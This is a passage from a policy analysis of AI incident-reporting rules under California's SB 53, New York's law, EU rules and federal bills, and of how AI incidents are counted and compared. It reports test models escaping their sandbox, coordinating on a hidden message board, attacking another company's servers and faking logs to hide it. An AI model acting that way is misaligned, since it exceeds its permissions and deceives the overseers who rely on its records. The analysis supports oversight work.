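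At the time, OpenAI was running an evaluation designed to measure hacking. The law's exclusion for evaluations applies only to the deception item, and only when the evaluation was designed to elicit deception. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the exclusion too broadly when it says the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation. KQED also points out that OpenAI had told the models to hack but had not told them to break into another company's servers.

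The remaining requirement is that the deception demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk". The law doesn't say how large an increase is material, or what to compare it with. OpenAI could argue that its models were trying to steal the answers to a test, which is far less serious than killing 50 people. But about 1,200 agents found the secret message board and 700 joined the attack, which relied partly on a previously unknown software flaw. A model that can do this and conceal it could do far more damage with a different goal.

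The state was right about the first three items, but its conclusion on the fourth is debatable. The public evidence about the faked logs came out after Snow spoke, when OpenAI and the outside investigators published their reports 16 days later. The spokesperson's statement suggests that the office did not change its position.

SB 53 defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, and the state's form includes a question about whether an incident involved internal use. The models' status as internal or unreleased therefore did not decide whether the incidents had to be reported. It is less certain whether the law covers a model partway through training, because the model may not yet have passed the threshold of 10^26 operations.

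The EU might have required a report, because OpenAI has signed its code of practice, which asks companies to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models within five days. It is less clear how the code applies to an unreleased model that attacks another company during a test.

### What OpenAI, Wiener and the attorney general did next

OpenAI opposed SB 53 before it passed, but in August 2026 the company asked for a broader law and stronger cybersecurity requirements. Under its proposal, developers would have to report a break-in that could compromise another organization's confidential information, even if no one was injured.

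This would also affect OpenAI's competitors. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Darren Kimura, chief executive of another company, warned that smaller companies may find such costs harder to absorb. That is a reasonable objection to the security requirements, but a short report about a break-in costs much less. California could adopt the broader trigger without the rest of OpenAI's proposals.

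State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that he still considered it strong but thought more work remained. He later told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the attack. That bill would have required annual outside audits, which might have revealed the weaknesses in OpenAI's test environment beforehand. Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna said they did not regret opposing SB 1047, and Khanna wants federal regulation.

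Newsom's office replied that SB 53 was "designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The law requires a state department to recommend updates every year, starting by January 2027, to the definitions that determine which models and developers it covers. This requirement doesn't include the definition of a critical safety incident, which determines which incidents developers must report, so legislators would have to take up changes to that definition on their own initiative.

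Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation into the attack and sued OpenAI in November. He alleges that a lack of safeguards led to the attack, according to CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). A lawsuit may give the state access to documents that a company would not have to include in an SB 53 report. But it comes months after the event and gives other developers a reason to be careful about what they put in writing.

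Evidence of what OpenAI knew could matter a great deal. The company let the outside investigators examine only the period from June 26 to July 13, although it had noticed irregular activity in May, and the investigators agreed not to assess how well it had responded. LaRoche (2026) argues in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that the three state laws have a related weakness, because they require companies to report incidents but don't specify what investigation should follow or what evidence companies must keep.

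### The bills in Congress

Federal legislation would require reports of dangerous behavior such as attempts to evade human oversight, according to Merken and Scarcella. They quote a sponsor who called it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill". Several proposals compete:

- Representative Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, which he introduced in the House in June 2026.
- The FRONTIER Act, the July 2026 House bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat.
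- The bipartisan Senate proposal of September, which the Federal Trade Commission would enforce.
- A framework for frontier AI from Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, discusses it for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

Congress had not enacted any of these bills by the fall. Any that have not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

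A federal law could replace the state ones or work alongside them. Londono argues that it must override state law, because a patchwork of rules is costly and confusing. The states have prepared for a federal law that works alongside theirs. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that all three let a developer meet certain state duties by following a substantially equivalent federal standard. In California, the Office of Emergency Services must first approve the federal standard. A developer that follows an approved standard would not have to send California a separate report, but the office must withdraw its approval if the standard later becomes too weak.

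A federal copy of SB 53 would reduce duplication but keep the narrow reporting trigger. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) adds that the law has no systematic way to check whether companies comply, so the state depends on news stories, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. ARI, an advocacy group that favors AI regulation, published this eight months before the Hugging Face attack.

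The whistleblower protections apply only to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. An engineer who runs training jobs and notices an agent on the open internet might not be covered, though California's general whistleblower law could still protect her. To qualify for the AI-specific protections, she would also need reasonable cause to believe that the company had broken the law or that a catastrophic risk had created a specific and substantial danger. A company doesn't break the law by staying silent about an incident it isn't required to report.

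The fines add little incentive to report. In the earlier example, an honest report cost a company $20 million. With a $1 million penalty, hiding the incident would still cost less, even if the state caught every company that did so. Smaller frontier developers must also report, but SB 53's penalties apply only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

### Should the law wait for harm?

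The case for a narrow trigger is partly practical. A small office can properly review a few reports of deaths and major attacks, but could miss them among thousands of reports of agents posting unwanted comments. Companies also find it easier to tell whether someone has died than whether a model's behavior was dangerous. If the rule is vague, they might report everything or nothing, depending on how cautious they are.

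Lawmakers also risk choosing the wrong trigger for reports while the technology is changing quickly. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, compares the three state laws in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The paper considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. That reasoning supports laws like SB 53 over technical mandates, but it doesn't support any particular threshold for reports, since a law that requires them only after somebody is hurt produces little transparency about earlier incidents.

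In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe the purpose of SB 53 as producing evidence for later policy. They warn that acting too early could entrench rules that don't work. But they also say California will need to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and they expect incidents like those of 2026 to become more frequent. Some of the people who worked on the report have since joined the Office of Emergency Services, Anthropic or OpenAI, so they know the problem well but are no longer all independent observers.

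Suppose that one in every 1,000 escapes from a test environment injures somebody. If developers must report only escapes that cause injury, the state will receive its first report after about 1,000 escapes, on average. If they must report every escape, the state will learn of the first one, but it will receive about 1,000 reports over the same period. Reading them at half an hour each would take 500 hours, less than a third of one employee's year. Investigating them all at 500 hours each would take about 280 employees a full year. The state could therefore read every report, as long as it investigated only a few.

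Another problem with harm-based triggers is that developers often can't see the harm. *Designing escalation criteria* gives the example of a model that helps somebody with a chemical or biological weapon. The developer may find the conversation in its logs but not know what the person did next. Under SB 53, it would generally have no critical safety incident to report until the help had caused catastrophic harm. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger wouldn't require an earlier report, because it applies only to critical safety incidents.

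The same paper proposes requiring an early report when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the cause and the resulting harm. This rule would cover the weapons example but not every strange output. It would not clearly have covered the first warnings at OpenAI, because staff who saw in May that an agent had forbidden internet access had little reason to think that severe and irreversible harm was likely.

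A simpler option is to require a report whenever a model gets into another organization's systems without permission. That would have covered the disclosed break-ins by models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. Constantin says none of the breakouts disclosed during the summer triggered SB 53. Engineers can usually tell whether a model has broken in, and no one would have to estimate catastrophic risk.

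This rule would not have sped up OpenAI's first disclosure. OpenAI connected its models to the attack on July 20 and told the public on July 21, before either a 72-hour deadline (July 23) or a 15-day deadline (August 4) would have expired. The rule would probably have made more difference for incidents that companies disclosed late or only after someone asked, such as the break-ins by Google's models.

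The state would have received a warning before the attack only if the law had required developers to report unauthorized internet access during tests. With a 15-day deadline, OpenAI would have had to report what it observed in late May by about mid-June, roughly a month before the attack. Many such reports would describe harmless configuration errors, for which a short monthly list might be enough, as it is for minor robotaxi crashes.

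Broadening the trigger for reports would not help if companies stopped looking for incidents. SB 53's deadline starts when a developer discovers an incident, but the law doesn't define discovery. Under NHTSA's crash-reporting order, by contrast, information from any source counts as notice. OpenAI's proposal to require monitoring as well as reporting would help, because a company that must monitor its tests has less to gain from not knowing about incidents.

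### Who sees the reports

California exempts these reports from its public-records law. Legislators justified the exemption by saying that publication could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That is a good reason to withhold details of an unrepaired security flaw. But the exemption has no time limit, so it also covers flaws the developer repaired long ago.

A developer must state the date of the incident, why it qualifies, whether it involved internal use and, in "a short and plain statement", what happened. It may, but doesn't have to, send an amended report when it learns more. The law keeps the report out of public files but doesn't keep it out of court, as Moran's bill would, so a company has some reason to write very little.

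The Office of Emergency Services or the attorney general may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, state agencies and the federal government. The law has no procedure like NASA's alerts for warning other developers, even when they share a testing contractor, as Meta and Google did.

New York's reports, too, are exempt from the state's public-records law, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Once several states receive reports, each might see only part of a pattern. Narayan's *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (2026) suggests that states exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. This could help officials in different states recognize the same fault, though the public would still not see the reports.

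Very little is known about what companies have filed. California's portal accepts confidential reports from developers and the public, but the Cal OES page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* gives no count of them. The office must review every report from a developer but may choose whether to review those from the public. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". New York opened its developer registration portal on November 10, but companies there do not have to report until January.

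California's first annual summary is due from January 1, 2027, and will go to the legislature and the governor. It has to combine the reports and leave out names. There are so few frontier developers that even a brief description could identify one, so the office may publish little more than a total. That total could be zero even if there were many break-ins like the one at Hugging Face, because the state doesn't count those as critical safety incidents.

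## Can AI incidents be counted and compared?

To compare AI incidents, regulators need to know how much people used each system, which system was at fault and what counts as one incident. All three are harder to establish for a general-purpose model than for a car or a drug.

### Sessions, versions and incidents

Researchers can measure driving in miles and drug use in patients treated, but general-purpose models have no agreed unit of use. A session might be one question about a recipe or five hours of an agent reorganizing a company's accounts. If customers move from short chats to long agent tasks, failures per session may rise while failures per hour fall. The best unit also depends on the harm. For bad medical advice it might be conversations about medicine, and for deleted files it might be tasks in which the agent had permission to delete files.

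Frequent updates are another problem, because a monthly rate can hide a faulty version. Suppose a chatbot handles 100 million sessions in a month and users report 12 cases of dangerous advice, a rate of 0.12 per million. If nine of those reports concern a faulty version that ran for three days and handled 10 million sessions, that version's rate was 0.9 per million, 27 times the rate for the rest of the month.

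It also isn't obvious what to count as a single incident. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. For example, when OpenAI's agents left roughly 17,000 posts on a German wiki, an analyst could have counted one incident or 17,000.

### From 12 reports to 30

Some months later, the same chatbot handles 400 million sessions a month and receives 30 reports. The number of reports has risen by 150%, but the rate has fallen from 0.12 to 0.075 reports per million sessions.

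A news story about dangerous advice, or a new button that makes reporting easier, could also raise the count from 12 to 30 without any change in the model or its use:

| Situation | Sessions | Failures | Share reported | Reports | Reports per million sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 million | 120 | 10% | 12 | 0.12 |
| More use, safer model | 400 million | 300 | 10% | 30 | 0.075 |
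| News story or report button | 100 million | 120 | 25% | 30 | 0.30 |
| More dangerous model | 100 million | 300 | 10% | 30 | 0.30 |

An outsider who sees only the number of sessions and reports can't tell whether a rise in reports came from a news story or a more dangerous model. The company could run the same questions through the old and new versions of the model to see whether the answers got worse. It could also check whether the new reports describe old events, or whether complaints about unrelated faults rose when the reporting button was added.

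The lower rate after use grew doesn't prove that the model became safer either. If the model still failed at the same rate per session, 400 million sessions would contain 480 failures, and 30 reports would mean people reported about 6% of them instead of 10%. Because the counts are small, chance alone would also produce a fall at least this large about 12% of the time if neither the failure rate nor people's willingness to report had changed.

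### Whose failure was it?

A company that builds an app on another company's model may not disclose which model it uses. Sidhu and colleagues reviewed the public safety frameworks of 11 developers and found that only Microsoft's and Nvidia's explicitly covered tracing what happens once other businesses and users have the model or its outputs. The other developers may do more than they publish.

Hugging Face did not know whose models had attacked it. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) uses the case to argue for stronger information-sharing requirements.

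People may disagree about what caused a harm even when they know which model was involved. One case in the AI Incident Database concerns a 2026 school shooting in British Columbia. ChatGPT had reportedly flagged violent chats beforehand, and OpenAI allegedly did not alert the police. If that is true, the automated detection worked, and the failure was in how the company responded. Whether to count the case as an AI failure depends on the purpose of the count.

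### Two databases that rely on the news

Without systematic reporting, researchers depend heavily on two public collections. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs one of them, a largely automated monitor. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events. Language models sort the AI-related events, about 1,000 a day, into incidents that caused harm, hazards that could plausibly cause harm, and unrelated news. The methodology page puts the number of incidents and hazards found each day at about 10 in one place and 30 in another.

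The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, so later coverage is likely to become a separate event. A death and a lawsuit over it a year later could therefore count as two incidents.

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* also defines its categories loosely. Its entries for December 1, 2026, include a plan by Nvidia and SpaceX to put a data center in orbit, listed as a hazard. One entry, listed as a single incident, combines a test on a simulated network in Britain with real cyberattacks on the Canadian government, and the Canadian attacks apparently also have their own entry.

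The monitor had about 19,533 entries by then. The OECD points out that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. This usefully corrects for the growth in coverage, but the amount of AI news is a poor measure of exposure to AI systems. If newspapers doubled their coverage of AI companies' stock prices, the share would fall without any system becoming safer.

Contributors to the AI Incident Database submit mostly news articles, and human editors decide which submissions describe a distinct incident. Mengesha and colleagues report that 123 named contributors had supplied 84% of the database's 5,866 submissions. The database's totals therefore depend partly on what a fairly small group of people read and search for.

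*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) describes 109 records that editors added to the database from February to April 2026. The largest category, with 22 records, was scams and consumer fraud using synthetic media. Atherton had been searching Balkan news sources for cases missing from the database, and at least nine of the 22 came from Albania, Kosovo, Croatia or Bulgaria. One fake video of the Croatian footballer Luka Modrić dated from 2023. The searches made the database more complete, but a chart of records by the date they were added would show a wave of fraud in spring 2026, even though some of it happened years earlier.

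News coverage favors sudden, dramatic harm to people who speak English and can attract attention. Mengesha and colleagues give the contrasting example of a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalizes residents of certain postcodes. No individual can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone identifying the pattern.

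An incident database can also lead to news coverage. According to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, *The Guardian* ran a story about a post on the AI Incident Database's blog that called deepfake fraud "a default business model", and the story's headline described the post as a study. The blog drew on news reports, so readers could easily mistake the newspaper story for independent confirmation.

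### Estimating harm and use separately

Mengesha and colleagues propose that analysts first specify who is at risk, what exposes them, which harmful event to count and over what period. The analysts then estimate the change in harm and the change in exposure separately. Under this proposal, a trend is "escalating" if both use and harm per use are growing, and "mitigating" if use is growing but harm per use is falling. The chatbot with 30 reports in 400 million sessions would be mitigating, provided people had not become less willing to report.

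They tried the method on chatbots, asking in how many US conversations a user sought support about suicide or self-harm and received a reply that encouraged it or failed to discourage it.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching records in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
| Matching entries in the OECD's monitor | 8 | 77 |
| Individual cases left in the OECD's monitor after removing duplicates and general stories | 1 | 3 |
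| Estimated conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated conversations with a harmful or inadequate reply | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with such a reply | 60% | 33% |

Only three of the OECD's 77 matches remained after the researchers checked them, so a raw search result can be a very poor count. The estimates suggest that chatbots became safer per conversation but that about 1.6 million more conversations went badly, which makes "mitigating" a somewhat too reassuring label for the trend.

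The estimates rest on weak data. The researchers took OpenAI's figure of 0.15% of weekly users, from October 2025, and applied it to every major chatbot in both years. The estimated growth in exposure therefore reflects growth in the number of users and can't show whether a larger share of them were in distress. The failure rates came from OpenAI's tests on "challenging" conversations, which probably went wrong more often than ordinary ones, and OpenAI was measuring improvements in its own models. With rough allowances for uncertainty, the method gave a 59% chance that the trend was mitigating, a 10% chance that it was escalating and a 32% chance that the direction was unclear.

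The method allows analysts to say that they don't know. Mengesha and colleagues decline to give an estimate when the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. They could not classify the trends in cyberattacks or deepfake scams, partly because nobody reports failed attempts.

### Checking a database against crash reports

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* adapts how health agencies handled incomplete case counts during the COVID-19 pandemic. It assigns each type of AI harm to one of six phases instead of estimating an exact rate. The phases are no recorded occurrence, rare occurrence, rapid expansion, persistence without effective controls, persistence with effective controls, and a return to rare occurrence because the controls work.

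Driverless cars offered a rare test of this, because California requires companies to report collisions whether or not journalists notice them. The researchers compared those reports with the AI Incident Database's records from 2019 to early 2025. The database listed at most four incidents a month, while the state reports listed up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two series was 0.12, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Allowing for delays in news coverage raised it to 0.20 at most. When the researchers used each series separately to assign each month a phase, the two assignments matched in 15% of months, against 10% expected by chance.

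This is strong evidence against using the database's monthly counts to track the number of collisions. It is weaker evidence against using them to track serious crashes, because California's reports include minor ones that no newspaper would cover. The database's records also included some Tesla crashes with a human supervising and a few incidents outside California.

The researchers argue that experts could still learn a lot by reading the cases. Using only the database, the researchers identified the start of Waymo's testing in California, Cruise's expansion and Cruise's withdrawal, all of which affected the amount of driverless driving. But they already knew this history and had the state's data, so a fair test would need experts without that knowledge or data.

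There was no official count of deepfakes to check against. The researchers adjusted 296 incidents for online search interest and for the popularity of deepfake software on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The adjusted series rose in March 2022 and stayed high, while the raw counts did not surge until 2023. The software's popularity among programmers is a weak measure of how many people use it to deceive someone, but the result held when the researchers varied their assumptions.

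Knowing the phase doesn't help much if nobody can act on it. After one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, the company suspended all its self-driving operations. Nobody could shut down deepfake software in the same way, because anonymous users had already copied it thousands of times. The database recorded a clear drop in risk after TikTok changed its policy in August 2020, but none after later international declarations and laws. That suggests governments may do better by working through the platforms where people share deepfakes, though other events could explain some of the difference.

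### Would recorded incidents trigger legal duties?

In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) compared 480 cases from the AI Incident Database with nine provisions of the EU's AI Act, its data protection law and a voluntary US framework. In 77% of the cases, they found no evidence of the monitoring that the AI Act requires. Where they judged the act's duty to report serious incidents to be relevant, 83% of the cases showed no sign of a report. But 58% showed that someone had withdrawn, suspended or recalled the system, often after public pressure.

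These figures don't show that companies broke the law. The cases date from 2020 to 2026. Most happened before the relevant parts of the AI Act applied, and some happened outside Europe. The researchers also used software to search accounts of each incident for keywords, which would usually have missed a confidential report to a regulator.

A study of 480 AI incidents found at least partial compliance with the monitoring rule in 88% of the incidents that companies detected themselves, compared with 5% of those that outsiders detected. Much of this gap comes from the method, because the researchers used how an incident was detected as part of their evidence of monitoring. Companies detected only 24 of the incidents themselves, which isn't surprising because the collection was built mostly from news stories, and a problem that a company finds and fixes quietly may never appear in the news.

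Official reports won't necessarily provide better counts. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* found that most of the reporting provisions it examined name a body to receive reports but don't define what triggers a report, the deadline, or either one. When the trigger is undefined, a rise in reports could just mean that companies had started to read the rule more broadly. Even the EU's more detailed definition of a reportable incident may leave out a purely digital break-in, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*.

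### Models that nobody can observe

The three state laws rely on developers to report, which works poorly for open-weight models that anyone can download, modify and run on their own computers. The developer doesn't receive the conversations, can't see the permissions users give an agent, and may never hear about an accident.

Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that New York should extend reporting to the whole supply chain. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that publicly available models running locally could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. Whether the state laws apply depends on how much computing power was used to train a model, but that is a poor guide to the risk from a small, efficient model with access to a company's network. Matias and Zhang would base the rules on how independently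 a system acts, where people use it and which tools it has.

Under such a rule, the electricity company in the earlier example could have to report the woman's hospital admission. EU law already contains a partial version of this rule. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) explains that a business that uses a high-risk system and identifies a serious incident must tell the system's provider and the authorities. If the business can't reach the provider, it takes on the provider's reporting duty.

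Extending the duty would require small businesses to spend time and money on reporting, and many would know little about what had gone wrong inside a model. Matias and Zhang suggest the state could reduce this burden by building better reporting infrastructure. A short form for the business, with technical questions left to the developer or an investigator, would also help. But somebody who uses an open-weight model to attack others won't report it, and a hobbyist with a faulty agent may not know that a rule exists. Regulators would still need reports of those cases from victims and from the companies that host models or run the affected services.

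### What a usable report would hold

New York's reporting form must ask for the same few basic facts as California's, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. Those answers don't let anyone compare incidents. A fuller report from the electricity company might contain:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Model version | The versions before and after the update, with dates |
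| Setting | Disconnections for unpaid bills, supervised by a clerk |
| Permissions | The agent can read customer files and order disconnections |
| Evidence of cause | In repeated tests, the new version missed the scanned letter and the old one found it |
| Severity | One hospital admission |
| How it was detected | A phone call from the customer's daughter |
| Exposure | The agent handled 1,600 accounts with medical letters that month |
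| Retained logs | The letter, the order and a record of the agent's actions, with the date the company plans to delete them |

Sidhu and colleagues propose a template that covers many of these points and lets companies mark dates and damage as known, estimated or unknown. Its form for first and follow-up reports has no separate field for how the incident was detected, how much the system was being used, or which logs still exist. Those omissions would make it hard to calculate an incident rate or investigate further.

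Companies have reasonable objections to several fields. Exact version numbers could tell competitors how often a developer changes its models. A developer could instead publish a code that only the regulator can match to a version, though the regulator would need some way to verify the match. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* argues that the EU's rules point toward proof of which version was running, although the AI Act doesn't specify how to provide it.

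Publishing a detailed list of an agent's permissions could help an attacker, and describing the setting could identify a customer. The public report could use broad terms, such as "can change customer accounts", while the regulator receives the details. There would be less reason to withhold the details from the public once the company had fixed the weakness.

Evidence of what caused an incident may include a company's private instructions to the model, which the company could consider a trade secret. Test results showing that one version fails and another doesn't are less sensitive and often more useful. Investigators also need records that the model can't alter, because its own explanation isn't enough. Matias and Zhang warn that training can give models incentives to mislead investigators.

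Privacy is the main problem with reporting severity. In a small town, the date and cause of one hospital admission could identify the patient, so a public report might give only the month and the region. Companies might also worry that describing how they detected an incident would help people evade their monitors, but a simple category, such as "customer complaint" or "automated alert", would reveal very little. Federal crash reports already record how carmakers learned of crashes.

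Exposure is commercially sensitive because usage figures can reveal a company's sales. Publishing a range would protect that information, but a wide range would make the rate useless. If the chatbot company with 30 reports disclosed only that it had handled between 100 million and 500 million sessions, the rate could be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.30 per million, and nobody could tell whether it had risen or fallen from 0.12. A range of 360 million to 440 million would put the rate between 0.068 and 0.083, which is enough to show that it had fallen. Alternatively, the company could give the regulator the exact figure and let the regulator publish the rate, but anyone who knew the number of reports could then work out the usage.

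Logs raise the hardest privacy questions, because they can contain medical letters, passwords and private conversations. Sidhu and colleagues cite research showing that attackers can sometimes recover sensitive information even after a company has removed names. A report therefore shouldn't include the logs themselves, but it could list what the company has kept so that investigators could ask for the relevant parts. Sidhu and colleagues recommend restricting access to logs and storing them so that any tampering is visible. Keeping logs longer for investigators still increases the amount of data that hackers could steal.
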